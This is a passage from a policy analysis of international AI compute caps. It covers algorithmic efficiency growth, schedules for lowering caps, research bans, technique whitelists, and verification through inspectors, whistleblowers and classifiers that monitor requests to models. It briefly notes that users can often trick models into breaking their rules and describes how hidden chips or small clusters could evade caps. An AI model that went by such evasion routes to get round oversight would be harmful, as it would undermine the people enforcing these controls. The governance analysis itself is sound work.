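There must be some minimum number of operations that any method needs to train a dangerous model. If that minimum is above the cap, the cap can hold indefinitely. Nobody knows what that minimum is, but progress could stall well before reaching it.

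One possible cause is that AI helps with only part of the training process. Amdahl's law applies to the operations in a run as well as to research time, so if AI can't reduce half of them, A can't rise above 2. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most where people can check a result with few resources, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. An agent that can reach only the low-hanging fruit gives researchers one large gain and then adds little. In the lifetime formula, such a gain divides G instead of raising m. A one-time threefold gain at g = 3 would shorten the cap's life by exactly one year, whereas doubling the speed of research would halve it.

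Data could also run short. Better filtering of web text probably gives a one-time gain. Companies can add post-training data more easily, and AI systems could help design the practice tasks that models learn from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely to stop that progress.

Governments could create a limit on experiments more directly than any other bottleneck. Better AI normally brings in revenue that companies spend on more chips, and under a training cap they could still use those chips for experiments and AI assistants. If the agreement also froze the total number of chips, research would depend on the existing stock, and the longer lifetimes in the feedback table would become more plausible. The regime Barnett analyses tracks new chips and sends them to monitored data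 centres, which doesn't by itself stop the stock from growing.

METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Anthropic was also free to buy more chips and train larger models, so the finding is weak evidence about how a company with a frozen chip supply would progress.

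### What could make it sudden

A single invention can take years off a cap's lifetime. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited the Transformer alone with an efficiency gain of about 7-fold. At g = 3 and m = 1, another gain of that size would remove almost 1.8 years at once, and if the gap G were less than 7, it would close the gap entirely. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a 352-fold gain for the Transformer, which would close even a 100-fold gap.

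Barnett thinks an entirely new approach to AI that needs far less compute could make training thresholds obsolete, though he regards such an approach as more speculative. He considers this almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make researchers forget a method.

Partial automation could produce shorter spurts. If AI becomes very good at improving one part of training, A could rise quickly until the other parts hold it back. A government that estimated the cap's remaining lifetime during such a spurt would underestimate it, and one that made the estimate just before the spurt would overestimate it.

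The first large gains might also be in skills that AI research itself needs, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and his co-authors think progress in these skills could accelerate while broader abilities lag, because computers can check the results more easily. A capped model might then become a much better AI researcher before it became dangerous in other ways. The lag would give governments some warning, but only if they could examine the new models. METR needed access to Anthropic's unreleased models to measure the acceleration there, and a company under a cap would have even more reason to keep its best training methods secret.

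## Lowering the cap over time

Governments could lower the cap as training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency, A, triples in a year and the cap falls to a third of its previous level, the most capable model that anyone can legally train stays about as capable. Most plans for a falling cap include little detail about who decides on each cut and how quickly. Lowering the cap also stops working at some point, because a handful of unmonitored chips can eventually carry out an illegal run.

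### How the proposal developed

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a worldwide ceiling on training compute in a *Time* magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He didn't give a starting level or rate, or say who would decide.

Miotti wrote the idea into a draft treaty later that year. It would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. He writes in his summary that they will need to lower the cap as algorithms improve, and the treaty text also mentions new prompting techniques as a reason to revise it. However, the draft commits the parties only to holding the review and has no voting rule for changing the cap. An international agency would later take over the job, but the parties would first have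 to negotiate its creation.

*Keep the Future Human* focuses more on making the caps hard to break. Aguirre wants to enforce them through law and through security features built into AI chips, and his executive summary gives no procedure for lowering them. Building a cap into hardware could make it harder to lower, since governments would need a secure way to update chips that companies had already installed.

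Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed procedure. The head of their technical body, the Director-General, can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with the United States and China, and every member, including any country that joins later, has a veto.

Either country could therefore restore the old cap a month after an emergency cut. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so it could train a full-size model almost as soon as the cut lapsed. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it helps the agreement resist short-term pressure to relax its limits, but the rule also makes it hard to lower a cap that has become too high.

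### How fast the cap has to fall

To keep the effective compute of the largest legal run constant, governments would have to lower the cap as follows:

cap after t years = starting cap / g^t

The table shows how soon the cap would reach certain levels at three published estimates of g, the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency.

| Fall in the cap | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
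| From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| From 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| From 10^27 to 10^22 FLOP | 10.5 years | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |

AI research assistants shorten these times. If g would otherwise be 3, METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI may have made research there about 2.7 times as fast. At that pace, the cap would have to fall about 19-fold a year, going from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about a year and a half.

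Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP with the methods known when the agreement starts, and governments can enforce a cap down to 10^22 FLOP but no lower. Efficiency would have to grow 10,000-fold before a run at the lowest enforceable cap became dangerous. That would take 8.4 years at g = 3, 4 years at g = 10 and 2.2 years at g = 60. A cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would last about half as long.

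The cap's starting level doesn't affect when lowering it stops working, provided that governments lower it in time. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and one that starts at 10^25 both become useless once a run of 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model. A lower start does give governments more room for mistakes along the way.

Lowering the cap may also slow AI research. If the cap falls as fast as efficiency rises, newly trained models don't get stronger, so they don't become better research assistants and most of the feedback loop stops. In the earlier example with fixed numbers of people and chips and moderately diminishing returns, removing a loop of strength 0.6 more than doubled the time efficiency took to grow 100-fold. The cap could then fall much more slowly and still offset the efficiency gains. Some feedback would remain, because developers could still fine-tune older models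 and build better software around them.

### Schedules, reviews and tests

A treaty could lower the cap on a preset schedule, after regular reviews, or when tests show that models trained just below the cap have become too capable.

| Design | Information needed | Delay | Who can block a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A forecast of algorithmic progress | None if the forecast is right | Nobody, short of changing or leaving the treaty |
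| Periodic review | Measurements of recent progress | Up to the full interval, plus time for a decision | Any country with a veto, or enough countries to defeat the vote |
| Test-based trigger | Reliable tests of models trained near the cap | From the first worrying result until the cut takes effect | Nobody if the cut is automatic, any country with a veto if it needs approval |

A fixed schedule is hard to block because the parties agree to every cut when they join. Its weakness is that it relies on a forecast of efficiency growth. If the treaty cuts the cap to a third each year but efficiency grows tenfold a year, the largest legal run has 11 times the intended effective compute after two years and more than 120 times after four. If efficiency grows by only a factor of 1.5 a year, the largest legal run has a sixteenth of the intended effective compute after four years, and developers lose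 useful models for no gain in safety.

Reviews can correct such errors, but efficiency keeps growing between meetings. This table shows by how much:

| Time between cuts | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
| 3 years | 27-fold | 1,000-fold | 216,000-fold |

Miotti's yearly meeting might be frequent enough at g = 3, but probably not at g = 60. In Scher and colleagues' plan, a technical body can propose new thresholds at any time, so adjusting the cap doesn't depend on the conference that reviews the whole agreement every three years, which would be far too slow.

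If test results triggered cuts to the cap, no one would need to forecast research progress. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this, since their technical body could test any model trained under its supervision. Inspectors would also have the training code and data, so they could see whether developers were getting more capability from the same compute. But a worrying result would only inform the decision whether to lower the cap, which either the United States or China could veto.

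Tests also come late, because they need a trained model, and a dangerous one might already be impossible to contain. The cap would therefore have to be lowered at weaker warning signs, such as a model that could do a substantial part of AI research, and early enough for the cut to take effect before a dangerous model appeared.

Such warning signs are easy to miss. MIRI notes that test results are often a poor guide to real-world performance, and that testers may fail to elicit all of a model's capabilities. Developers would also have a reason to hide progress if a strong result led to a lower cap. Under the MIRI draft, supervised runs may use only approved methods, so a developer with a secret, more efficient method wouldn't reveal it there. The tests would measure progress in the approved methods, which may be well behind the best methods in existence.

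The most promising arrangement would lower the cap on a schedule by default, use reviews to correct the rate, and bring the next cut forward if test results were worrying. Because cuts would happen by default, a country could veto a proposal to cancel a cut, but not the cut itself. The schedule should assume fairly fast progress, because governments can raise a cap that turns out to be too low, but they can't undo the training of a dangerous model.

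### Starting low as a buffer

Governments can allow for late decisions by setting the first cap well below the level they consider dangerous. A cap at one tenth of that level allows for a delay of 2.1 years at g = 3, one year at g = 10 and about seven months at g = 60.

This is part of MIRI's case for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the compute used to train the best models of 2025. MIRI doesn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it compares the uncertainty about where danger begins to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

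Some of the buffer would disappear before the agreement took effect, which MIRI assumed would happen one to two years after the proposal. Over that time, efficiency would grow 3- to 9-fold at g = 3 and 10- to 100-fold at g = 10. Negotiators could avoid this loss by agreeing on a formula that lowers the starting cap during the talks.

How low the cap should start also depends on its purpose. A government worried about job losses might want no new model to surpass those already in use, because even small improvements could affect many workers. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and hopes the dangerous level of capability is well above that of today's best models. It still recommends staying below those models as a precaution, and it accepts that setting the cap too low would sacrifice a great deal of value.

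### Where lowering stops working

A cap is useful only if inspectors can find the chips that could be used to break it. The MIRI draft relies partly on small clusters being slow. The largest cluster that anyone may run unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

That protection weakens quickly when the cap falls. In one year, 16 H100s can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year, it drops below that amount in under eight months. Once the cap reaches 10^22 FLOP, the same 16 H100s can exceed it in about a week, and a single H100 can do so in about four months. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

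Governments could also lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. To keep the two-year barrier when the cap reached 10^22 FLOP, they would have to monitor anything faster than 0.16 of an H100, roughly the speed of one high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit from 16 to 8 H100s, but that would offset only about seven months of progress at g = 3.

Enforcement gets harder as the cap falls. Scher and colleagues judge that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that even the existing limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. A cap could therefore become hard to enforce against determined violators well before it reached 10^22 FLOP.

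A very low cap would also affect people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. MIRI set its threshold for supervised training at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists and other ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

The supervision threshold has this problem from the first day. To keep supervising models of the same capability, governments would have to lower it along with the cap. After two years at g = 3, the threshold would be about 10^21 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s can perform in less than a day, so developers could break the rule before most inspectors could respond to a tip-off.

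The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but, as Scher and colleagues point out, left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect. A compute cap could likewise stop falling at the lowest level that inspectors could enforce. Better methods would then erode it just as they erode a fixed cap.

### Models trained before a cut

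Developers will still have the models they trained legally under an earlier, higher cap. If each cut comes on time, this matters little, because a model trained last year with more compute and older methods should be about as capable as one trained this year with less compute and better methods.

The effects of a late cut are much harder to undo. Suppose governments leave the cap unchanged for three years and then lower it 27-fold to offset progress at g = 3. Models trained just before the cut would have 27 times the effective compute that governments meant to allow. Researchers could keep using those models as assistants and train smaller models on their output.

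Miotti's treaty bans the possession and use of any system above the cap, so lowering the cap would make existing models above the new limit illegal. But as with models released before an agreement, no government could reliably recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded. Governments could keep recall possible by requiring developers to hold the weights of models near the cap in monitored data centres, at least until tests had shown that those models were safe to release.

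Advance notice of a cut gives developers a reason to train as many models as they can before the deadline. If the schedule is well chosen, this rush does little harm, because the models stay within the intended level of capability. A rush before an emergency cut could be dangerous, which is a good reason to let the Director-General make such cuts without notice.

### Limits that existing laws can adjust

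Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to change the Act's compute threshold when necessary to reflect developments in the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change by objecting, normally within three months. National parliaments don't have to approve it.

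EU lawmakers already expect compute thresholds to become outdated, since they provided for updating theirs to reflect the state of the art. But this is only a partial precedent for a falling cap. The EU threshold decides which developers have extra duties, so setting it at the wrong level would do less harm than setting a ban at the wrong level. The Commission can also place those duties on a developer whose model is below the threshold. And updating the threshold could mean raising it, if the leading models use more compute each year.

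The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer match. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by the treaty without an amendment that each country has to ratify. Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years. The parties then try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

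The parties have used this procedure to speed up their original plans. The 1987 text would have halved production and use of CFCs, the main ozone-damaging chemicals, by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996. In practice they have made these decisions by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made it harder for one country to hold out.

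The protocol's pace would be too slow for AI. Its first major tightening came after three years, and in that time algorithmic efficiency would grow 27-fold at g = 3 and 1,000-fold at g = 10. Manufacturers also had substitutes for many uses of CFCs, whereas a developer who wants the most capable model possible can substitute only better methods for training compute, and those methods erode the cap.

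Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. The parties can adopt a technical change if the convention's executive council recommends it and no country objects within 90 days. If a country objects, the proposal goes to a full conference, which can still adopt it. A similar rule would let most cuts to the cap take effect without a vote, though 90 days is a long wait if efficiency is growing 60-fold a year.

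### Objections to a falling cap

A country that leads in AI may refuse to approve cuts, because it has the most to lose from them. This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, since the two countries with vetoes are also the two leaders in AI. Majority voting would remove the veto, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to join an agreement that lets other countries outvote it on something this important. A schedule of cuts that both accept at the start is more realistic. Either could still leave, but the draft requires 12 months' notice and makes the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters.

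A falling cap would not make companies' investments worthless, though companies may object that it would. Developers can use the same chips to run existing models or carry out smaller training runs. The loss is particularly small under a low cap. MIRI estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and nobody would build a large data centre just for that.

The objection is stronger under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about four months, and a company might build a cluster mainly for such runs. After three years at g = 3, the largest legal run would take the same cluster four to five days. Governments could compensate owners or give them time to find other uses for the chips. States have accepted larger direct losses for arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other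 naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

The third complaint is that nobody can plan around a cap that an official may change overnight. Scher and colleagues share some of this concern and want careful reviews to stop overzealous officials from imposing restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. A published schedule with a clear rule for faster cuts would help companies more than a promise of long notice. Six months' notice, as under the Montreal Protocol, would let efficiency grow 1.7-fold at g = 3, 3.2-fold at g = 10 and 7.7-fold at g = 60. Governments that give this much notice have to set the cap lower by the same factor.

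## Restricting research on training algorithms

Lowering a compute cap stops working once a dangerous training run is small enough to hide. Governments could delay that point by restricting the research that makes such runs smaller. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a halt to dangerous AI development can't last without them. AI capability grows through both more compute and better algorithms, so it would keep growing if governments limited only compute.

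They also worry about sudden jumps from a single invention or an approach other than deep learning. Large gains seem possible, since today's models need far more data than people do to learn.

A research ban can be useful without stopping every project. If the gap is 100-fold, efficiency triples each year (g = 3) and AI makes research 2.7 times as fast, a fixed cap lasts about a year and a half. A ban that halved the speed of research would extend that to about three years, and one that cut it by 90 percent, to about 15. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so under these assumptions even a 90 percent cut might not be enough.

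### What the MIRI draft would restrict

Article VIII of the draft lists four kinds of restricted research:

- Training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- Methods for training a model across many separate sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

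The first item covers most of the work that raises A. It is meant to include post-training and methods for running finished models, so a better way to make a model reason for longer could count. The other three items mainly protect the inspections. For example, more efficient chips draw less power, which makes a data centre easier to hide. The coalition could also add research outside machine learning, such as brain-inspired AI, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

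A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and open it to the division's review. Governments must prevent banned research on their territory and must not support it elsewhere by funding, teaching, publishing or supplying chips. This rule is broad because a company in one country could hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

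The draft keeps research on narrow applications legal and encourages it, such as work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The exemption does not cover work that advances general cognitive abilities. This limit is easy to apply to a program that reads X-rays, but harder for a new optimiser that a medical team develops for such a program, because the same optimiser might train a language model more efficiently.

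A bigger problem is that the draft does not define "significantly" and "dramatically" with numbers. Few people would call a 10 percent saving in training compute dramatic, yet 22 such savings in a row reduce the compute needed tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past innovations gave gains of less than a factor of 2. The division would therefore have to restrict quite modest improvements or accept that they will keep making training more efficient.

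Each member country sends a representative to the division, which answers researchers' questions and can move the boundaries as the field develops. Boundary changes follow the same procedure as changes to the compute thresholds, with a veto for the United States and China and 30-day emergency powers for the Director-General. A country that is ahead in a new method would have a reason to keep it legal.

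### How a technique whitelist works

A technique whitelist is a list of approved training methods. Under the draft, it applies to training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which go through these steps:

1. The developer gives the technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the compute.
2. The body's staff examine them at the training site or through a secure system. They also agree on small changes that the developer may make during the run.
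3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on the whitelist. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes.
4. During training, the technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and pause the run.

Inspectors only have to notice that an unfamiliar method isn't on the list, not predict whether it is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would treat a new method in the code as evidence that someone had done restricted research.

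Finding an unlisted training method at a company wouldn't be conclusive evidence of prohibited research, because companies already have secret methods and might have developed it years before the agreement. Governments could require companies to disclose their existing methods at the start, though companies would resist showing them to inspectors from a rival country.

Developers could also improve a run without using a recognisably new algorithm, by finding better settings for an approved optimiser or choosing better training text. In Patel and Han's small experiments, newer data saved more compute than newer training recipes did. A whitelist of algorithms would therefore also have to cover ways of selecting and generating data, though inspectors would at least have access to the data itself.

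The largest gap is below 10^22 FLOP, where developers need no approval and nobody checks their code. The ban on research still applies there, but a violation would leave little trace. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could complete about 50 runs a year just under that limit. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that could erode a cap needed less than 10^22 FLOP for all their reported experiments. A small team could discover and test a method without being inspected, then save it for a large run on hidden chips. The whitelist would not cover better software around an existing model, because such software requires no training.

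The whitelist is more useful against companies that want to sell their models openly. A company couldn't use an illegal method in a monitored run without showing it to both governments. That removes much of the commercial reward for finding such a method.

### Verification through people

Because inspectors can't see small experiments, the draft relies heavily on watching the people who might run them. Under Article IX, each country assigns a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency also provides a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident.

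The United States and China would check each other's compliance in three ways. Their officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it. They would track where those people work, so they might notice if several optimiser specialists left for an obscure company. They would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. American nuclear regulators similarly keep two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

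Whistleblowers are the other main source of information. The draft cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop people from reporting violations, and it requires governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A credible report could lead to an inspection at short notice. However, the United States and China must both agree to the inspection. Either could therefore block one on its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites.

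All this assumes that few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues put the number at thousands or tens of thousands, based on rough estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
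| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The smallest figure is based partly on an interview with the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a leading model. But finding a better optimiser in small experiments takes less experience than running such a project, so the number of people who could improve training efficiency is probably larger.

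Interviewing even the 70,000 conference-goers seems possible. If each person had two interviews a year and one team could do 200 a year, governments would need 700 teams, or 50 if they interviewed only the 5,000 company staff. The interviews might not work, though, because a state running a secret project could coach or threaten its researchers.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. He describes the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach" and says he isn't sure it works. Few others have developed the idea. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include tracking researchers' employment, and both come from MIRI.

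### When AI systems do the research

Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. The draft makes governments responsible for all banned research on their territory, so a person who told an AI agent to search for a better optimiser would break the rules. But interviews, employment records and whistleblowers can expose such work only if people know about it.

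Even partial automation makes secret research harder to detect, because it lets projects use smaller teams. Suppose a project needs the output of 100 researchers, and each person on it has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 63 percent a year. If AI makes each researcher four times as productive, 25 people can do the same work, and the chance falls to 22 percent.

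AI assistants also let more people do this research. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents can do all the engineering for some research projects. Someone with modest training could therefore now run experiments that once needed a specialist. As long as agents remain poor at choosing a direction and judging results, experienced researchers are still scarce, and governments gain something by tracking them. That benefit shrinks as models get better at choosing experiments.

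A research ban would therefore have to cover what people use AI models for. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes monitoring data centres for prohibited research as well as prohibited training. The draft itself, written in 2025 when models were weaker research assistants, concentrates on training.

### What monitoring the use of models would take

Scher and Thiergart identify two conditions for monitoring how people use a model. Inspectors must know about every running copy, and every copy must have the required oversight. The simplest way to meet the first condition is to keep the model's weights inside a few secure data centres. These must be secure against the developer too, since the developer or its government might want to run a secret copy.

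For the second condition, a program called a classifier could check what users ask the model to do. AI companies already use classifiers to detect attempts to make biological weapons. To make sure that a company hadn't switched its classifier off, inspectors could rerun a sample of requests in a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024 suggest that all this would take much longer to prepare than measures aimed at people:

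| Measure | Technical feasibility | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with researchers | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Classifiers that check requests | Medium | 1 to 2 years |
| Keeping weights in known data centres | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Controls on nearly all AI chips | Medium | 2 to 6 years |
| Models that refuse to help break treaties | Medium | 1 to perhaps 100 years |

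Efficiency research is hard for a classifier to recognise because it looks like ordinary programming. Suppose people send a model 100 million requests a day, of which 10,000 concern banned research. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 9,000 correct warnings and about a million false ones. Someone would have to sort through them and would see a lot of private code. A second AI system could do the sorting and report only its verdict, but both countries would have to trust it.

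Developers could also train models to refuse work that would violate the agreement, including efficiency research if the agreement bans it. Scher and Thiergart think this could be cheap enough to be worthwhile, even though users can often trick current models into breaking their rules. This training would offer little protection if users had the weights and could retrain the model.

Models with public weights are the hardest to control. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a small cluster. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could probably run such a model. To control the model's use, governments would have to find and monitor much smaller clusters. If the model ran on consumer hardware,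 they probably could not control it.

A government also couldn't solve the problem by ordering a company to delete its model, because training leaves many copies on different chips and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that none remain. If inspectors couldn't verify how a data centre was using its chips, the last resort would be to switch them off, which would also stop ordinary AI services that the agreement is meant to preserve.

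Monitoring seems achievable within a few years for models that run only on their developers' servers, but it may never be achievable for a capable research model with public weights. Governments that want to keep a research ban possible therefore have a strong reason to act before anyone releases such a model.

### Earlier restrictions on research

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 comes closest to a ban on knowledge. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it, unless officials decided to release it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The act created a lasting system in which specialists decide what people may share, and Scher and colleagues model their Research Controls division on this system.

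Secrecy alone didn't prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from wartime spies. But a country that knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. The equivalent for AI is chips, and millions are already in private hands. Companies and universities around the world also know how to train models, whereas governments controlled most nuclear weapons research from the start.

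In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no access to classified documents. A court blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Scher points out that the case never got beyond a district court, so it doesn't bind other judges, and nobody knows whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional. The injunction delayed the article but couldn't keep the idea secret once outsiders could work it out. Many more people could work out a better training method than a hydrogen bomb design, and they can test it cheaply.

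Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can forbid patent applicants from disclosing or even using their inventions. They have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography alone. This shows that a government can suppress individual inventions without much public attention. But the law depends on inventors applying for patents, and an AI company can instead keep a better training method as a trade secret.

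Cryptography is a more discouraging precedent, and in some ways the closest one to training algorithms. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. The controls kept many American companies from selling strong encryption abroad, but the method still spread. PGP, a free encryption program, reached users around the world soon after its release in 1991. Like an encryption method, a training algorithm is a small amount of text that anyone can copy. One helpful difference is that people need a lot of expensive hardware to get the full benefit from a training algorithm.

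Scientists have also restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary rules for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some experiments entirely, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Researchers largely followed the rules, and the US government soon based its requirements for funded research on them. However, the biologists gave up a few experiments so that the rest of their field could continue safely, whereas an AI research ban would stop the most profitable work in the field, perhaps for decades.

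These cases support the modest claim that governments can legally restrict some research and slow its spread. None of the restrictions stopped a large commercial field from improving its main product. Scher uses the cases only to argue that a ban on AI research isn't unthinkable.

### Objections and replies

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching a training method would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The courts haven't settled the question. People often cite *Bernstein v. United States*, an encryption case, as proof that computer code is protected speech, but Scher says that it, like the *Progressive* case, isn't strongly binding. Restrictions on running experiments would probably be easier to defend than restrictions on describing them. A treaty that required both could leave the United States in breach if its courts struck down the restrictions on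 describing experiments.

Critics could also say that a ban would sacrifice useful science. The exemption for narrow applications protects much medical research, and doctors could keep using existing models. But they would lose whatever better general-purpose models might have contributed, and nobody knows how much that is. Scher and colleagues expect little damage outside AI but accept that the restrictions on AI research may have to be fairly broad.

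Safety research is harder to separate from the banned work. For example, Anthropic's AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. This was safety research, but a better way to do it would also have been a better training method. Governments could put such projects in the controlled class, where they could continue under review. This would slow safety research, although researchers would also have more time to finish it before more dangerous models appeared.

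Vague boundaries would discourage some legal work, because cautious universities would avoid any research that might be banned. Quick rulings from the Research Controls division would help, and so would a short public list of banned topics, but a narrow list would allow more efficiency gains.

Secret state programmes are a more serious threat. Scher worries that the United States and China might each set aside some chips and a few top scientists before inspections began. Even an honest government couldn't prove that its classified programmes involve no AI research without opening them to inspection. Barnett replies that there are so few top researchers that a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. That is reasonable for a large project, but Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors could miss a handful of people working on a new approach with common hardware.

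Hidden chips would make such a project more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. They also find that detecting hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training runs get smaller. A research ban could help even if some research continued, by delaying the point at which a given stock of hidden chips is enough for a dangerous training run.

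Some researchers might move to countries outside the agreement. Governments could offer them good jobs at home, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. Scher also suggests adapting the methods that states use to keep intelligence staff from defecting. Those methods would severely restrict people who never chose to do secret work. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, and they propose narrow legal authority, public reporting and international oversight as safeguards.

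### Milder restrictions and the July 2026 letter

Governments could start by withholding money or limiting publication. In 2014 the United States stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but it didn't ban them. A similar funding pause would have little effect on AI companies, which pay for their own research. Limits on publication would slow the spread of methods between laboratories, which would hold back those trying to catch up more than those at the frontier. They would also hide progress at the frontier from the people trying to measure it.

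A narrower ban could cover only methods for training across many small sites. Companies still publish these methods, which directly undermine the monitoring of large clusters. Such a ban would affect far fewer researchers, but A would keep growing.

Governments could also monitor research before restricting it. MIRI suggests a path in which the United States and China first track AI research within their own borders and share limited information, then adopt binding restrictions only after testing ways to check on each other. Barnett recommends that companies report their progress in automating AI research, which would help governments judge when a ban on human research was no longer enough.

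In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control, and says that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

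As thezvi points out, the employees' letter asks governments to prepare the means for a slowdown without deciding to use them. This is more limited than the demand to slow AI down that Gold (2026) describes in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The letter doesn't propose a research ban or specify any tools. Methods for monitoring how people use models would fit the request well, since a government must detect automated research to control its pace.

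OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* on a new process between the White House and AI companies that could influence how the companies develop and use advanced AI. Many of its details were confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it would do anything to pace automated research.

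## Capping effective compute instead of raw compute

Governments could allow research into better training methods, rather than restrict it, and account for those methods when measuring a training run. The cap would then apply to effective compute, A × C, instead of the raw number of operations, C.

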